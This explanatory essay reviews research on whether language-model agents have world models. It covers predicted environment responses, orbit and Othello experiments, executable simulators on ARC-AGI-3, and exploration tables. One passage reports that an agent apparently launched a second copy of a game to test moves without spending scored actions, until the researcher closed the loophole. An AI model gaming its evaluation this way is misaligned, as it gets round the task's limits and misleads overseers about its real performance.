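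Small errors can also add up. If each prediction has a 77% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 in a row right is about 0.5%. With 99.9% accuracy per prediction, that chance rises to 98%. Li and colleagues tested the effect by having agents carry out whole tasks in an environment simulated by the trained predictor, then replaying the same actions in the real one. In the household environment, the replayed actions succeeded on average 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment, but in the shop this ratio was only 67%. The shop's search results were the main difficulty. When the predictor started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

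### New rooms and unusual actions

Li and colleagues checked whether the predictor had only memorised the training households by testing it on new layouts of familiar rooms, and then on room types absent from the training. In both cases, agents' success rates inside the predictor stayed close to their real success rates. Li and colleagues conclude that the predictor had learned how households work in general rather than particular layouts.

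This is a real but limited success at generalisation. The new rooms followed the same rules, so a drawer in a new kitchen opened with the same command as before. The predictor also still received the contents of every cupboard. A household where taking an object required a different command, or where closing a drawer locked it, would have tested whether the model could revise what it had learned.

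The predictor was trained on sessions recorded by GPT-4o, and it was often less reliable for weaker agents, whose actions were more unusual and less sensible. In another laboratory experiment, a predictor trained on 4,000 GPT-4o sessions had a replay ratio of only 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of sessions, drawn from four different agents, raised the ratio to 0.81. An agent facing an unfamiliar task will probably take many odd actions, and such a predictor is worst at anticipating the results of those actions.

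The trained models also needed much more experience than an agent has on an unfamiliar task. An agent closing the books of a new subsidiary, for example, has only its current session to learn from. The trained models' accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 recorded sessions in the household, laboratory and adventure games, and at around 70,000 in the shop. On the online services, it was still improving at 160,000 examples.

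Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are no longer leading models, and newer ones may predict better. But general training still seems to leave room for improvement. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained language models on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict how terminals, phones, websites and other environments would respond. The team reports that these models predicted better than existing frontier models, though on its own benchmark.

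### Accurate predictions from shortcuts

A model can predict well without understanding what produces the outcomes it predicts. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately from geometric patterns, such as the elliptical shape of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits could learn Newton's law.

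Researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It had 109 million parameters and saw no ordinary text. It learned to predict positions in new solar systems very accurately. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit them, they got a different and nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. One involved only the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they applied the same search to a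 simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

A possible problem with the test is that no model could work out a planet's own mass from its positions, because that mass has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this. They gave the model two true force values from each test orbit, which left distance as the only thing that changed, and they trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Neither change led to the right law.

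A better objection is that the model had no reason to learn about forces. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so geometric patterns like Kepler's were enough to predict every orbit. The model also took no actions and pursued no goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It had an excellent world model of orbits by the definition used so far, which is a representation that predicts the next state. Vafa and colleagues have a stricter standard, that a model can also apply its knowledge to a new question about the same world.

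The cause of the failure is still disputed. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the result but treats its cause as an open question, and its subtitle points to inductive biases, the assumptions that a model's design and training build in. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. So a network can find the right law by learning to predict orbits, but apparently not every network that predicts well does so.

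Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly included Newton's law. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force values for ten of them, then asked for the remaining values. The results were mostly poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the failures look more like unretrieved knowledge than a missing world model. The test was also small, with only five solar systems.

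### Legal moves without the whole board

Other experiments in the same study illustrate such a shortcut. A counter on a line of five squares, for example, can move left, move right or stay put. One of these moves is illegal at each end, but all three are legal on the middle squares. A model that only has to name a legal move can mostly treat the middle squares alike, though it still has to notice when the counter reaches an end. All five types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested always named a legal move. But when the networks learned new tasks, they were more likely to confuse two squares that had the same legal moves than two that didn't.

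Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency in the board game Othello. Other researchers had earlier trained a model, nicknamed Othello-GPT, on lists of moves and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. Many people took this as evidence of a world model, though later analysis suggested that the model relied on rules of thumb. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the reconstructed board still had the right set of legal moves.

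However, learning to predict moves had taught the networks enough about the board to help with questions they hadn't trained on, although their knowledge was incomplete. After this training, a transformer could learn to identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

### Three ways to lack a world model

The claim that an agent lacks a world model can mean that it has none for this environment, that it has an inaccurate one, or that it has a good one and doesn't consult it when choosing an action. If an agent posts an entry to a locked month and then reports that the books are complete, any of these could be the reason:

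| What is wrong | What the model predicts about the entry | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | Nothing better than a guess | A manual, or a chance to explore the software |
| An inaccurate world model | That the software will accept it | Evidence against the prediction, and a lasting record of the correction |
| A world model that the agent does not consult | That the software will reject it | A harness that asks for a prediction before each action |

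A researcher could distinguish missing knowledge from failed generalisation by stopping the agent's run just before a mistake and asking a copy of the model, in a separate session, what the software will do next. The test would need many such cases and a simple baseline, such as predicting that the screen won't change.

Probably few current language models lack a world model entirely. Even without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted well over half of the household environment's responses exactly.

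Inaccurate world models seem much more common. The shop and the online services provide direct evidence, as does the story in which Claude forgot that an object was in a jacket in the closet. Training that improves prediction can also improve behaviour. Li and colleagues trained an agent to predict how the household and laboratory would respond before training it to act. This agent was more successful than one trained only to act, and the Qwen Team reports similar gains on seven benchmarks. As in the transfer experiments, some of the improvement could come from learning which commands are accepted.

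There is also good evidence for the third problem. Okcu and colleagues' agents often represented a grid world better than they acted in it, and the models that moved puzzle pieces diagonally could recognise those moves as illegal when asked. A better predictor wouldn't help such an agent much unless the agent was also made to use it.

A wrong prediction can come from missing knowledge, such as when nobody told the model that December was locked. It can also come from failed generalisation, such as when the model has read that locked months reject entries but still expects this entry to go through.

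## What happens when an agent is given an explicit world model

An agent that often mispredicts what its actions will do could put its expectations into a separate program, which it can then test and correct. Building and using such a program usually takes six steps:

1. The agent acts and records each transition, meaning the state before the action, the action, and the state after it.
2. It writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Alternatively, researchers train a model to do this.
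3. It runs the program on every recorded state and action, and corrects the program wherever a prediction differs from what happened.
4. It uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, which costs no moves in the real environment.
5. It carries out the sequence and compares each result with the prediction.
6. At the first mismatch, it stops, adds the new transition to the record and revises the program.

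A program can pass the check in step 3 and still be badly wrong. For example, a game might have six squares in a row. Squares 1 to 3 are white, square 4 is blue, square 5 is a pit and square 6 is the exit. The player starts on square 1, and the only key moves it to the right. After three presses the player is on square 4, and the agent writes a program in which every press moves the player one square.

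This program reproduces all three recorded moves. It also predicts that a fourth press would drop the player into the pit, so the agent finds no route to the exit. But a press on a blue square moves the player two squares, which would carry it over the pit and finish the level. The agent cannot discover this by repeating the check, because the record contains no press on a blue square.

Suppose it presses the key anyway and wins. At least three rules now fit all four moves: blue squares double the move, square 4 doubles it, or every fourth press doubles it. If the next level has a blue square at position 2, two presses will take the player to square 4 under the first rule and to square 3 under the other two. Designers often tell agents to prefer short, general rules over special cases, because a rule about square 4 is unlikely to help on a different board.

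### An agent that writes its own simulator

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested this loop in May on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where players must discover the rules and lose credit for wasted actions. The agent ran in OpenAI's Codex and had to fill in three Python files: one for the effects of actions, one for reading and redrawing the screen, and one for planning. Ready-made tools replayed the recorded moves through the agent's program and carried out its plans, stopping as soon as the real screen differed from the predicted one.

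The agent finished 15 of the 25 games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.29% with GPT-5.4. Outages and usage limits cut short seven of the ten games that GPT-5.5 didn't finish, so the count of 15 may be slightly too low. But some of those runs had already used over 1,000 actions on a single level.

Results for individual games were erratic. GPT-5.5 was much better overall, but it scored only 57.8% on ft09, where GPT-5.4 scored 100%. In another game, GPT-5.5 used 1,586 actions without finishing the first level, while GPT-5.4 finished four levels. Rodionov suspects that an agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong program and then keeps refining it instead of looking for alternatives. In the six-square game, such an agent might keep improving its route-finding code even though the level can't be solved under the program's incorrect rules.

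Some agents found an easier way to get an accurate world model. In an early version of the harness, one appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without using up scored actions. Rodionov closed this loophole and discarded the results.

### Does the model need to be a program?

The May study had no comparison agent without an executable model. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler design:

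- The textual version keeps a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable version also maintains a simulator and planning code, in whatever form the agent chooses.
- The simplified version adds regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The verified version adds fixed templates and tools that replay every recorded attempt, and it must reproduce each settled screen exactly, cell by cell.

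Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort. Rodionov measured cost in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), weighted by price:

cost = (reused input) / 60 + (new input) / 6 + output.

A run with 60 million reused input tokens, 6 million new ones and 1 million output tokens therefore costs 3 million. In the table, the score out of 100 comes first, followed by the cost of all 25 games in millions:

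| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | **39.2** (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | **53.7** (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | **65.6** (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | **74.8** (222) |

Requiring a simulator did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the executable version did worse than the textual one at both effort levels, perhaps because maintaining the program distracted the agent from the game. The verified version always scored highest, but with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort it cost more than three times as much as the textual version and scored 2.3 points higher. Switching the textual version from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at high effort raised its score by 24.7 points and used fewer weighted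 tokens, though OpenAI's list price for each one was twice as high.

The small differences are unreliable because each version was run only once per setting. In one game, the verified version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.8, while the textual version scored 90.6. If the verified version had matched that score, its average would have been 3.4 points higher, which is more than its lead. Rodionov attributes the low score to tunnel vision in that run, since the verified version did much better at the same game in the other three settings.

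The comparison also can't show how much the replay check itself contributed. The verified version added templates and helper programs along with the check, and no version had verification without simplification. The harness also didn't force the agent to run the check.

The study also has no comparison agent without an explicit world model, because the textual agent's written description of the rules is one. It is closer to the comparison proposed earlier, in which one agent has the rules as text and another has them as a working predictor, except that here the agents had to discover the rules. If agents' main weakness were working out the consequences of rules they had already written down, the executable version should have had a clear advantage. It didn't, but the textual agent could still write temporary scripts to test ideas, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

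Rodionov then tried the textual and verified versions with GPT-5.6 Sol in an updated harness:

| Version and effort | Score | Levels finished (of 183) | Actions | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, extra high | 92.3 | 178 | Not given | 32 |
| Verified, extra high | 99.0 | 183 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Textual, maximum | 96.0 | 183 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verified, maximum | 98.8 | 183 | 7,758 | 103 |

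The textual version finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baselines, which total 17,135. It did so without a required simulator, simplification prompts or a replay check. The verified version still played more efficiently and needed less reasoning effort to finish every level.

These results may not carry over to the hidden games. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the public games came out, so their training data may have included those games. Rodionov removed the names of the games and the benchmark from everything the agent could see, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance. This concern applies less to GPT-5.4, with which the verified version beat the textual one by 5 and 13 points. Verification may therefore help more when a model is weaker or has less prior knowledge of the game, but two comparisons are too few to establish that.

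A much simpler intervention may also help with tunnel vision. After an agent repeatedly fails a level, Rodionov's updated harness prompts it to consider what evidence it may have overlooked, form a new hypothesis and make a different plan. The verified version's score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8 to 82.0 when he added this prompt, though he also sped up the game software at the same time.

### Deciding what to test next

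A replay check can find errors only in situations the agent has already been in. The agent in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) also keeps track of what it hasn't tested. It combines a Python model of the game with written notes, which can include half-formed ideas, and a table of what happened when it tried each action on each type of object.

ARC-AGI-3 games involve no chance, so if the table lists different results for the same action on the same type of object, the agent must have missed a relevant difference. Once the player in the six-square game has moved one square on each of three presses and two squares on the fourth, the agent has a reason to look for what was different about the fourth press, such as the colour of the square.

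The table also ranks experiments. For each combination of object, action and circumstances, the priority is

1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of tries).

If the agent distinguishes colours, pressing the key on a white square has a priority of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 after three identical results. The agent has never pressed the key on a blue square, so that action has a priority of 1. The agent therefore has a reason to try the winning move even though its program predicts a fall into the pit.

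With Claude Opus 4.8, the full OPINE-World system scored 78.4% on the public games and finished 20 of them. Without the table, it scored 58.2% and finished 12. Rodionov's original agent scored 63.7% in the same comparison, so OPINE-World's other features do not explain its lead over that agent. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% without the system, so most of the total gain came from parts of the system other than the table.

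The failures without the table fit this explanation. In two games, the agent repeated similar sequences of moves and left other interactions untested. In a third, it never learned enough about how a button worked, and in a fourth it missed a projectile. Missing one necessary rule can make a level impossible, even if the agent has modelled everything else accurately. Random actions did not adequately replace directed exploration and often interfered with plans that would have worked. However, directed exploration sometimes led the agent to investigate things irrelevant to the goal.

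Courtis and colleagues also removed the agent's written notes in experiments on one of the harder games. Without them, the agent needed more actions, more rounds of programming and more tokens early on, when several explanations were still plausible. A program has to encode one rule, while notes can record that the colour of a square might matter and why the agent thinks so. This could also help explain why Rodionov's textual agents did so well.

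### Learning to predict before learning to act

Researchers can also train a language model to predict its environment before training it to succeed there. This produces an implicit world model, stored in the model's weights, but it also tests whether better prediction leads to better action.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* that ordinary reinforcement learning can narrow what a small model tries. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, this training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on single attempts from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts from 47.3% to 34.0%. Their method, SPA, first has the model play while describing the current state and predicting the next one. The researchers then replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states and train the model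 to imitate the corrected records before starting reinforcement learning.

They also added the coordinates of important objects to the text of each state. These are the model's success rates on single attempts:

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Small Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with coordinates | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
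| Prediction training, then reinforcement learning with coordinates | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

In Sokoban, the coordinates produced most of the improvement, so the model's main difficulty was probably reading a board made of symbols. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, prediction training produced most of the improvement. The predictions had to be correct, since training the model on its own uncorrected descriptions and predictions gave a Sokoban score of only 39.2%, worse than with coordinates alone.

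The benefit did not carry over to another game. After training on Sokoban, the model scored 15.9% in FrozenLake, slightly below the 17.2% it scored with no training. Both games involve moving around a small grid in four directions, so anything general the model had learned about such worlds should have helped in FrozenLake. Training on a small Sokoban board raised performance on a larger board with two boxes, but only to 0.9%, compared with 0.1% for a model trained directly on the larger board.

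Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once and relied on a simulator that reveals the true state, which an agent in an unfamiliar office system wouldn't have. The trained model also predicted the next state poorly. During reinforcement learning in Sokoban, its prediction accuracy rose from 31.9% to 46.6% and then levelled off, while its success at the game kept improving.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports broader transfer in much larger models. The team trained an internal model to predict one environment response at a time, without tools, and it then did better at tasks that require many steps and tools. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, a test of everyday digital work that the prediction training didn't cover.

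In one example, a mail server was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would consult its routing settings first, and ran out of time. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that changing those settings wouldn't help and fixed the list of recipients instead. Explicit predictions about a terminal in the model's reasoning were right 78.3% of the time after the training, up from 69.9% before.

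However, the published comparison includes only the model before and after this training, with no version that received the same amount of other training. Elsewhere in the same paper, the released model of the same size scores 65.4 on Claw-Eval without any world-model training, so the extra training only raised the internal model to about the same score.

### Practising inside a predicted world

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also uses its predictor as a practice environment for a separate agent. It generates 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, a platform for agents that do jobs such as scheduling and sorting email. Practising in them raised the agent's Claw-Eval score from 65.4 to 69.7. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the score reached only 66.7, so the quality of the predictor mattered.

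Practice in a poorly specified simulation can be useless. On Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 software applications, ordinary simulated practice changed the score from 32.4 to 31.5. Like the predictor that invented Japanese banks, the simulator lacked the contents of the databases. The researchers then gave it the details of the hidden databases and permissions, and had it introduce problems such as temporary errors and incomplete results. With these changes, the score rose to 36.1.

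The team invented entire worlds, such as a smartphone market in 2029, and used the predictor as a search engine for them. Its result snippets were designed to leave out the full answer. An agent trained in these worlds went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4, while one trained with a live search engine dropped to 1.5. On a real search test, the first agent scored 50.3% and the second 45.6%.

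Here the simulator addressed agents' failure to gather information. It was useful because the team made it less convenient than the real world, so that snippets were never enough. An agent that reads only snippets has a similar habit to one that lists the accounting manual but never opens it, and practice under these conditions might discourage both.

### World models that fail outside their own data

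A written world model can itself fail to generalise. In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a small language model predicts what will happen in a text game, another writes rules to improve those predictions, and a separate agent looks for events to which the first copy gives a low probability. In the game, seeds grow when watered, and baby animals grow when fed grown plants.

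A prediction counted as correct if the true result was among the model's top three choices. Without rules, the model never predicted that a seed would grow. With rules written during curiosity-driven exploration, it did so in 74% of cases, and a version trained directly on the recorded events got every case right. The wording of the game's observations was then changed, but the game's rules stayed the same. The version with written rules fell to 0%, and the trained version to 7%.

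Some of this was due to the new wording, since even the model without rules got worse at predicting simple movements. But the written rules often included examples copied from particular events, which no longer matched the text on the screen. An accounting agent would make the same mistake if it noted that "Roof repair inv. 0417" must be spread over the lease and then didn't apply the note to an invoice for "roofing works". Levy and colleagues think a stronger model and a preference for shorter rules might help, but they tested neither.

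*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldMind, a system for simulated household robots that writes rules from its mistakes. The agent predicts the result of an action and acts, then a language model checks whether the actual result directly contradicts the prediction. If the agent expects to put an object down but is too far from the table, it records that it must first go to the table. It also saves general methods from successful tasks and retrieves the two most relevant pieces of experience for each new goal.

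On two household tests with two older OpenAI models, WorldMind raised success rates by 3.6 to 9.2 percentage points over a standard agent. The best competing method was never more than 3.6 points behind WorldMind. On one of the tests, WorldMind did slightly worse than the standard agent with both models at tasks that depend on spatial relations. Its rules also helped other models and carried over between the two simulated households, but Ren and colleagues limit that claim to environments with similar objects and physical assumptions.

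Another limitation is that WorldMind makes a prediction only if the target object is in view or in its stored knowledge. Otherwise it acts without predicting and doesn't update its world model, so it may learn least about the most unfamiliar objects.

### What an explicit model could repair

An explicit world model can make up for missing knowledge if the environment's responses reveal the missing fact. An accounting agent that tries to post to a locked month will see the rejection and can add a rule about locked months, preferably after trying it in a test copy of the ledger. But the software accepts both correct and incorrect repair charges, so experimenting with it would not reveal the country's 2% rule. Someone has to provide the rule or a document that contains it.

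Failures are easier to fix when the agent knows a rule but doesn't recall it. If the agent writes the 2% rule into a program that runs on every repair invoice, it only has to recall the rule once, when it writes the program. A reminder to list the relevant local rules might be a simpler way to prompt that recall.

A simulator alone does little to help an agent gather missing information, as the six-square game shows. A record of what the agent hasn't tried is more useful, and the agent could use it to handle an unopened manual much as OPINE-World handles an untested button. But the agent can use the record to rank only the possibilities it has already distinguished. If it sees the manual as just another file in a folder of 500, the record gives it no particular reason to open that one.

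A program should help most with failed generalisation, because it applies a rule the same way every time. A correct program would always add the roofer's three invoices together before checking the threshold. But the agent could misread the rule while writing the program and compare each invoice with the threshold separately. The program would then make the same mistake on every job, and a replay check wouldn't catch it, because the ledger accepted all three entries as the program predicted. A worked example from the accounting manual would be a better test, since it includes the right answer.
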